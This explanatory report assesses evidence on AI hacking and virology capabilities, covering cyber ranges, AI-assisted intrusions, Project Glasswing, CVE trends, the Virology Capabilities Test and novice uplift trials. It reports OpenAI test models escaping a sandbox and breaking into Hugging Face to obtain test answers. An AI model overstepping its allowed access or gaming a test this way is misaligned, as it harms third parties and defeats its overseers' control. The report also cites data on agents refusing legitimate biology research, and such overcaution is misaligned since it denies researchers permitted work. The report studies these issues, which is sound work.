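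### Hacking compared with freelance work

Three of the models that AISI tested on its ranges also have scores on the RLI:

| Model | RLI automation rate | Result on AISI's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs |

The table supports the claim about tests. GPT-6 Astra reliably completed The Last Ones, a long and difficult hacking job, but would have failed about four in five freelance projects at the time. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, longer than the median freelance project, so task length doesn't explain why the model did better at hacking.

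But a range percentage comes from repeated attempts at one job, while the automation rate comes from hundreds of different jobs. GPT-5.5 would presumably also do well on a freelance project chosen to suit it if it had ten tries. To compare hacking with freelance work fairly, AISI would need many ranges that represent the variety of real networks, as the RLI's projects represent a variety of commissions.

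At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one success, but only if failed attempts have no consequences, as on The Last Ones. On a network with alert defenders, the first failure might lead them to close the way in, which would make the other nine attempts useless. The lack of defenders therefore makes each attempt easier and repeated attempts more useful than they would be in practice.

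### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Real intrusions can show whether models succeed when somebody is defending the network. The record begins in November 2025, when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It reported that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found secret information that was in fact public.

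Some outside security researchers were sceptical, partly because Anthropic hadn't published the technical evidence other defenders would need to check its account. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because an AI system can take thousands of small actions while a person makes a handful of choices. The AI will therefore do most of the work by almost any count of actions, though the person's choices, such as whom to attack, may matter more. It would be more useful to know how many organisations the group would have breached without Claude, which Anthropic's figures don't show.

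The best documented case of 2026 was an accident that happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the intrusion as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) explains that they were trying to get the test answers.

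This incident is stronger evidence of capability than the espionage campaign, because no human attacker was choosing targets or correcting mistakes. The models also broke into the real systems of a company that had defenders, although the defenders noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before it knew which model was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21.

OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test, and it believes the protections on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, an identical incident would be less likely with an ordinary user's account, but this offers little protection against an attacker who runs a similarly skilled model without those safeguards. The incident also can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, since it became public because the models succeeded.

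Tests that went wrong had other victims besides Hugging Face. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident with its own agents, and had resumed most of its testing by October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026).

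Accounts of deliberate attacks in 2026 are less detailed. Booz Allen, a consultancy that urges the US to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. In October, attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with an AI hacking framework (software that directs a model through an attack). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the FBI has warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using the same framework.

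The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but the attacks it describes are much less sophisticated than what the best models have done on Zero Energy. They exploit no new weaknesses, and the tools give attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attackers often use cheap open-weight models. AI makes the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run at scale, but also noisy, so defenders can spot them easily. The NCSC believes good basic security would have prevented nearly all of what it has seen.

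This fits the claim that models can be dangerous before they are broadly useful, though through the scale of their attacks rather than expert skill. A mediocre attacker that can try every possible way into thousands of organisations may do more damage than an expert who attacks one. If so, testing how difficult a task a model can complete may be a poor way to predict when the harm starts. The price of an attempt and the number of badly secured organisations could matter more.

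It is also unclear whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, at that time, experts hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. More AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more attacks overall, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

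Investigators also recognise AI in an attack most easily when its activity is conspicuous or when an AI company can see the attacker's account. A skilled group that ran its own copy of an open-weight model, and instructed it to avoid attracting attention, might leave little sign that AI was involved. The known cases therefore probably understate how many attacks use AI, and they may make AI attackers look clumsier than the best ones are.

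## Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws

The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 exploited no new software flaws. Attacks on flaws known only to the attacker are harder to stop, because users have no fix to install. These attacks require skill at finding flaws and at exploiting them, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced a large improvement in both with Claude Mythos Preview.

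Finding a software flaw, for instance by spotting a mistake in a program's code, is a different skill from building an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw to make the program do something unauthorised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concludes that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws was less clear.

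### Why exploits are the better sign of danger

A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would probably help defenders more than attackers. A developer who knows where a flaw is can usually repair it without building an exploit. An attacker with the same information still has to get past modern software's protections against such flaws, which few people can do.

A model that can write exploits is dangerous even if it can't find new flaws. Software companies publish details of the flaws they have fixed, and many users are slow to install the fixes. Attackers could use the model to exploit the published flaws against those users.

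Results for exploits are also easier to interpret than counts of reported flaws, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a reported flaw may turn out to be harmless. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look, so a bigger budget can raise it without a better model. But the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws isn't absolute, since some flaws are easy to exploit once found.

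### Early flaw-finding systems

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by its security researchers and Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable flaw in a widely used database program. The program's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the same skill on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, for which seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs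 for real flaws.

These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so they don't show what the best system could do alone. The teams spent an average of about $152 per task, while companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. That comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they are, because the $152 was spent whether or not an attempt succeeded, while companies pay researchers only for success. The figure also excludes the cost of two years of development.

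Two months after the final, the top RLI score was only 2.5%. But the comparison is uneven, because the teams had designed their systems for this one kind of work, and the freelance agents had no such specialization for tasks like making floor plans or animations. The contest also rewarded fast repairs, so it is better evidence of usefulness to defenders than of danger. After the contest, the finalists found 83 flaws in important software by March 2026, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

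### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could look for flaws in important software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the searches. In June it added about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), updated in May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in the first month. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

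Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because companies normally keep flaws secret until users have had time to install a fix. More is known about Anthropic's scans of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The scans flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. If the same share of the rest are serious, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

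The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated its severity. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, disagreed with its severity ratings even more. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about which flaws attackers are using.

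When Mythos Preview appeared, the best published RLI score was about 4%. An older model, Opus 4.6, earned that score, so it probably understates how many projects Mythos Preview could have done. The comparison still supports the claim that models reach expert level at some hazardous skills before they are broadly useful. But companies pay well for people who find software flaws, so Glasswing also shows that Mythos Preview was economically useful in one field.

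### A jump in exploit skill

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April, about seven months before the trend would have predicted a model with its score (90% interval of three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

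Two of the newer benchmarks test exploiting flaws separately from finding them, by giving the model a description of a real flaw and asking for an exploit. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, leaves the software's standard protections on, and gives partial credit for each of 16 levels of control the model gains. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, with the protections off and no partial credit. Its developers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Both benchmarks were hard enough to show differences between leading models, whereas top scores on several older ones were close to the maximum.

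The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger than an early version that some testers had used. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI says this partly explains why some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

The index is evidence against the Frontier Model Forum's view that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. However, it includes AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and network ranges, so it isn't independent of their results. If the true lead was only three months, the bottom of the interval, the jump was modest.

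In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview often produced exploits that would let an attacker run any code they liked, even when it had little information about the flaw. Earlier models had rarely done this.

### Better model or bigger budget?

Finding flaws is harder to measure, because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for it that the best models hadn't saturated. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, on which scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But according to Epoch AI, the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, so it doesn't have to find the flaw unaided.

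Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Glasswing, but also with a large rise in spending, as Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for equally thorough searches.

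The best test would give an older model the same budget and code. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the later total more impressive. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

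Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, was much less impressed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code that reported five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team agreed about one, which was of low severity. Of the remaining four, three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug with no bearing on security. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

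Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, but curl is an unusually hard test. Its developers had already used several AI tools on it, which led to 200–300 bug fixes in under a year, perhaps a dozen of them for security flaws, leaving fewer for the model to find. The result suggests that earlier tools were good, but it is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would compare with them on code that nobody had scanned. Stenberg acknowledges that the model may do better on other projects.

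The startup AISLE, which makes one of the tools that curl had used, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. It may be much easier to recognise a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out than to find it in the first place. AISLE also has a commercial reason to play down a competitor's model. Still, its claim fits Stenberg's view that all modern models are good at finding flaws.

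Stenberg and AISLE dispute that Mythos Preview was special, but not that AI can find flaws. Stenberg writes that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment can now use AI to find them. If he and AISLE are right, restricting one model does less to keep attackers from finding flaws. Their criticism also makes skill at exploiting flaws more important, because Mythos Preview had a clearer lead there.

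Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with this capability. Claessens (2026), in *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux*, reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system, and gained full control of it. OpenAI also prepared fixes and sent several hundred of them to the system's developers.

### More recorded flaws and more exploited ones

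Publicly reported software flaws usually get a number in a worldwide list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to people using AI to search for flaws.

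VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces only 442 of the year's CVE entries, or about 0.5%, directly to Anthropic. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so part of the growth in entries may not reflect more flaw-finding.

Attackers use only a small fraction of published software flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so the figure compares two counts from the same period and doesn't give the probability that attackers will use a particular new flaw. VulnCheck still put the figure at about 1.4% in November.

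If the total number of flaws doubles and the exploited share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At that rate, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 97,664 would include about 1,370. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the share was higher in 2025. Garrity found that exploited flaws rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while all CVEs rose by 45%, so the share must have fallen from about 1.8%. It had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023.

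Figures from Google's threat analysts (Greig, *Google*, 2026) and a count based on the US government's official list of exploited flaws (KBY Technologies, *CISA KEV 2026*, 2026) also show a rise.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by November 14 |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| Exploited flaws (official US list) | 224 | 324 by November 27 |

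The organisations use different definitions, so their totals aren't comparable. Each count of exploited flaws still rose, but less than the number of recorded flaws did. This is consistent with AI making attacks somewhat more common, though the counts don't measure how much damage the attacks did or how many would have happened without AI.

Google's analysts think the rise comes mainly from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that are already public, rather than from a surge in attacks on unknown ones. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. Google says attackers may find AI more useful for this than for discovering flaws themselves. If so, AI's skill at exploiting flaws is already contributing to harm, even though the attackers aren't using it on unknown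 flaws.

Garrity's data on how quickly attackers exploit flaws are mixed. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in that half, almost the same number as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The fall in the median may be partly due to rapid growth in the number of new flaws, because a larger share of exploited flaws will then be recent even if attackers are no faster.

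Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. This suggests that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others, but the count includes only flaws for which someone publicly credited AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it. If defenders later discover the attack, the flaw will go on the list without mention of AI.

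### Finding is faster than fixing

The same skill helps defenders because a flaw they find and repair first is useless to attackers. Software companies can also scan new code before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. Building exploits helps too, since a working exploit proves a flaw is real and saves a developer from investigating a false alarm. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may come mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

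Defenders benefit only if they fix the flaws they find, and fixes to open-source software have been slow. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated in June that dealing with all the possible flaws Anthropic had found would take about 2.4 years at the pace so far.

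The number of possible flaws then grew from 23,019 to 37,966 by November 2. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had received another 4,866 flaws that had no recorded fix. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

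The real figure is probably higher. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. The ledger also covers only the open-source scans, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). VulnCheck is right that open-source repairs lag far behind discoveries, but its figures don't show how much the whole project has achieved.

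Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check the findings. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which sped up reporting but left more of the checking to volunteers. Curl's developers received 45 such reports and had published 34 by early November. Of those 34, they had dismissed 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg writes that 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but the problems were so minor that he is considering leaving the programme.

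Companies that maintain their own code have fixed flaws faster. Anthropic says that business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could do so partly because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept each repair.

Garrity expects that giving defenders advanced models will help them more than attackers. This seems plausible over the long run, because each repair leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find. Stenberg says new flaws in curl are gradually becoming harder to find. For now, the advantage is weakest where a few volunteers maintain software that many organisations depend on. Even a prompt repair doesn't protect an organisation that takes weeks to install it, because attackers can start using a published flaw within days.

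## The virology test on which models outscored specialists

Researchers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let one try to make a dangerous virus, so most of the evidence on biology comes from written questions. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which o3 outscored 94% of specialists. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025. They worked mainly at the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics.

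### Questions from failed experiments

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test built to find out whether a model could replace the experienced colleague a virologist asks for help when an experiment goes wrong. The developers recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six. Sixty-eight of them contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work, which other experts reviewed and edited without knowing who had written them. After the developers also dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained.

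Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Many answers depend on tacit knowledge, which virologists learn from colleagues and experience rather than from textbooks. Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image and also test visual knowledge, such as the ability to tell from a photograph of cells how an experiment is going.

SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. It acknowledges that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is.

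### Why guessing fails and experts score low

In the multiple-choice version, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. Novices with web access scored only 5.1%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

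The scoring rule also gives low scores to people who know a lot. Suppose a question has six statements and a specialist has a 78% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is 0.78⁶, or about 23%, close to the specialists' actual average of 22.1%. A model with an 87% chance on each statement would score about 43%, close to o3's 43.8%. So o3 may be only modestly better than the specialists at judging individual statements, even though its score was about twice theirs.

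### How o3 beat 94% of the specialists

Each specialist answered questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. Zhang and colleagues report that the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues.

The specialists' average of 22.1% comes from these tailored sets, while o3's 43.8% covers the whole test. The developers therefore also compared o3 with each specialist on only the questions that specialist had answered.

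Suppose one specialist gets five of 20 questions right and o3 gets nine of the same 20 right, so o3 outscores that specialist. Another specialist answers ten questions in a different field and gets six right, while o3 gets five, so that specialist outscores o3. If o3 outscores 47 of 50 specialists, it has outscored 94% of them.

This method is demanding because each specialist answers questions only in their own field, while the model has to cover all the fields. But the 94% doesn't measure how large the wins were, and luck can decide the result when a specialist answers only a few questions. On another of its tests, SecureBio found that the only specialist GPT-5.5 failed to outscore had answered only two questions.

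Models have continued to improve since then:

| Model | Reported | Score on the full test | Specialists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | April 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | About 54% | 100% |

The last score, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, was the highest of any model SecureBio had tested. The share of specialists outscored can't rise any further, so only the raw score can measure further progress. The raw score may still stop well short of 100%, because SecureBio has found a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the experts' answer key.

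The first model to beat the median specialist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The VCT appeared 14 months later, so a public model had reached expert level on these questions before anyone could measure it.

Open-weight models have reached expert level too. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 of them on the text-only questions from a revised version of the test, which SecureBio released in July 2026. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, while the experts scored 21.1%. It was also the best open-weight model for hacking in AISI's July tests. On a separate test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse, all 13 models scored at least 48.3%, above the expert benchmark of 31%. The VCT's omission of the most hazardous material is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss its results.

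### Was virology early, or was all of biology?

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on the VCT but could do only 6.3% of the RLI's freelance projects. The two tests differ in format, so this gap is weaker evidence that dangerous capabilities come first than it appears. A better comparison would use harmless questions in the VCT's format.

SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test copies the VCT's format but covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it and again outscored every specialist, so there is no sign that the model was better at hazardous biology than at routine biology. These scores can't show which skill came first, because by 2026 models had outscored the experts on both tests.

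Older tests show the same broad progress. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, draw on a 2025 study by Lenni Justen that compared language models with experts on a range of biology tests. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above them and close to perfect on most of the tests. Several tests cover general biology or the interpretation of research papers, which are skills useful to ordinary scientists.

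In April 2025, models still scored slightly below experts on two tests of common laboratory protocols, which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott discuss in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). On one test, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%, and on the other, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. Models were well ahead of experts in virology, so these results fit the claim that dangerous capabilities come first, but differences in how hard each test was for people could also explain them.

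After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using language models in their work. A model's skill can therefore precede its economic use, even within one profession.

### From a high score to a real danger

The specialists would probably do better in their own laboratories than they did on the test. Half an hour is a short time to solve a hard problem, and people may try harder when the failed experiment is their own. They would also normally ask colleagues, which the test didn't allow.

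OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. All the models outscored an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus, which scored 80%. This suggests that in 2025 models could outperform most experts working alone, but not a group's consensus.

SecureBio's explanation of the VCT results is consistent with this. The correct answers are the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models have learned that consensus from papers, online forums and patents. An individual virologist has encountered only part of it. A virologist working alone may still be the right comparison for judging the risk of misuse, because an attacker can't easily ask colleagues for help.

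The choice of questions also favoured the models. The developers removed everything that non-experts could look up, which made the specialists' web access much less useful. They had a good reason, since a model that only repeats what a search engine can find adds little to the danger. But the remaining problems are unusually obscure, and a model's lead on them may be larger than its lead on a virologist's everyday work.

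A more basic objection is that answering questions about an experiment is different from doing it. Ho and Berg distinguish tacit knowledge that someone can put into words from physical skill that comes only with practice. The VCT can test only the first. It also doesn't test whether someone can get a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to do without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg think these objections are valid but don't rule out the danger. Virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative than the two other biology tests that AI companies used most. Even so, they trust low scores more than high ones, because a model that does well may or may not add much risk. A model that does badly probably adds little, but that conclusion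 holds only if the testers got the best out of the model.

Another objection is that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point where only an expert could help, and that the VCT covers the problems that arise at that point. This is plausible, but the test doesn't measure it, because each question is a single exchange in which an expert has already described the problem clearly and picked out the relevant details. Cai, who works at SecureBio himself, calls the VCT "pretty limited" for this reason in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

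People also don't always make good use of a model's knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI help scored 27.7% on the VCT, well below the 43.8% that o3 scored on its own. The novices' score was still nominally higher than the experts'.

In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say it is an open question how scores like these translate into real-world risk. Donoughe co-wrote the test.

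### Who should have access

Götting's team proposed restrictions without waiting for an answer. SecureBio suggests that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to help someone cause mass harm, such as growing the most dangerous organisms. Legitimate researchers and institutions would still have access. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary of the work, recommends limiting models without safeguards to researchers at institutions that meet biosafety standards.

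Hendrycks and Hiscott want companies to filter dangerous virology by default and lift the filter for vetted researchers. They would also keep AI agents with expert-level virology skills away from unvetted users, because an agent can carry out steps that a chatbot can only describe.

They argue that public models increase the risk by "orders of magnitude", since hundreds of millions of people now have access to skills that only a few hundred top virologists had before. This overstates the increase, because it treats a chatbot user as equivalent to a trained virologist, and most users have no laboratory or practical skill. The case for restrictions doesn't depend on this claim, because even a small increase in the chance of a pandemic could justify some inconvenience.

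Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security doubts that companies will voluntarily impose enough restrictions. He tells Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the law should require safety tests before release, because careful companies now bear costs that others can avoid.

The restrictions have made AI less useful to biologists. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 still passed virology requests to a weaker model and wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic promised to give vetted biologists access. Safeguards are therefore one reason a model's usefulness in biology may lag behind its hazardous skill. They can't explain the low RLI scores, since the RLI consists of work such as animation and floor plans.

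Safeguards often block the wrong requests. Wintermute et al. (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Depending on the model and software, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work, mainly because automatic filters stopped requests before the model could reason about them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which presents the same test, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using frontier AI: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

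Better filters could block less legitimate research. On a SecureBio test of safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts. But it refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, so it avoided frustrating researchers partly by being too permissive.

*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, warns that vetting may favour selected institutions and shut out ordinary academics in countries such as Brazil. A biosafety requirement could also shut out researchers who only analyse data and have no laboratory to certify.

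When a closed model refuses a question, researchers can turn to open-weight models, and so can attackers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, while every open-weight model in the comparison answered it. A molecular biologist gave the best of those answers 85%, compared with 75% for an answer from the older Opus 5. One of the 85% answers cost five cents. Open-weight models now outscore specialists on the VCT's text questions, so restrictions on closed models can no longer keep this level of advice from the public.

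## Trials of whether AI help makes novices more capable in biology

The virology test measured how well a model answers an expert's question. To find out what a novice can do with the answer, researchers can run a randomised uplift trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the groups are otherwise similar, and compare what they achieve.

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices with models from mid-2025. AI help made a large difference to novices' work on a computer, but no clear difference to whether they could complete a series of laboratory tasks.

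### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Working alone, 153 novices each had up to 156 hours to complete five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them made up the core series of steps: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself.

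Most of the novices were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how. Seventy-six of the 153 novices could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

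Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

AI looked more helpful on the individual tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
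|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference in success rates was in growing cells, where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but the researchers tested several tasks in two ways, so one significant result is only weak evidence.

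Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, even if only slightly.

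### What nine successes can rule out

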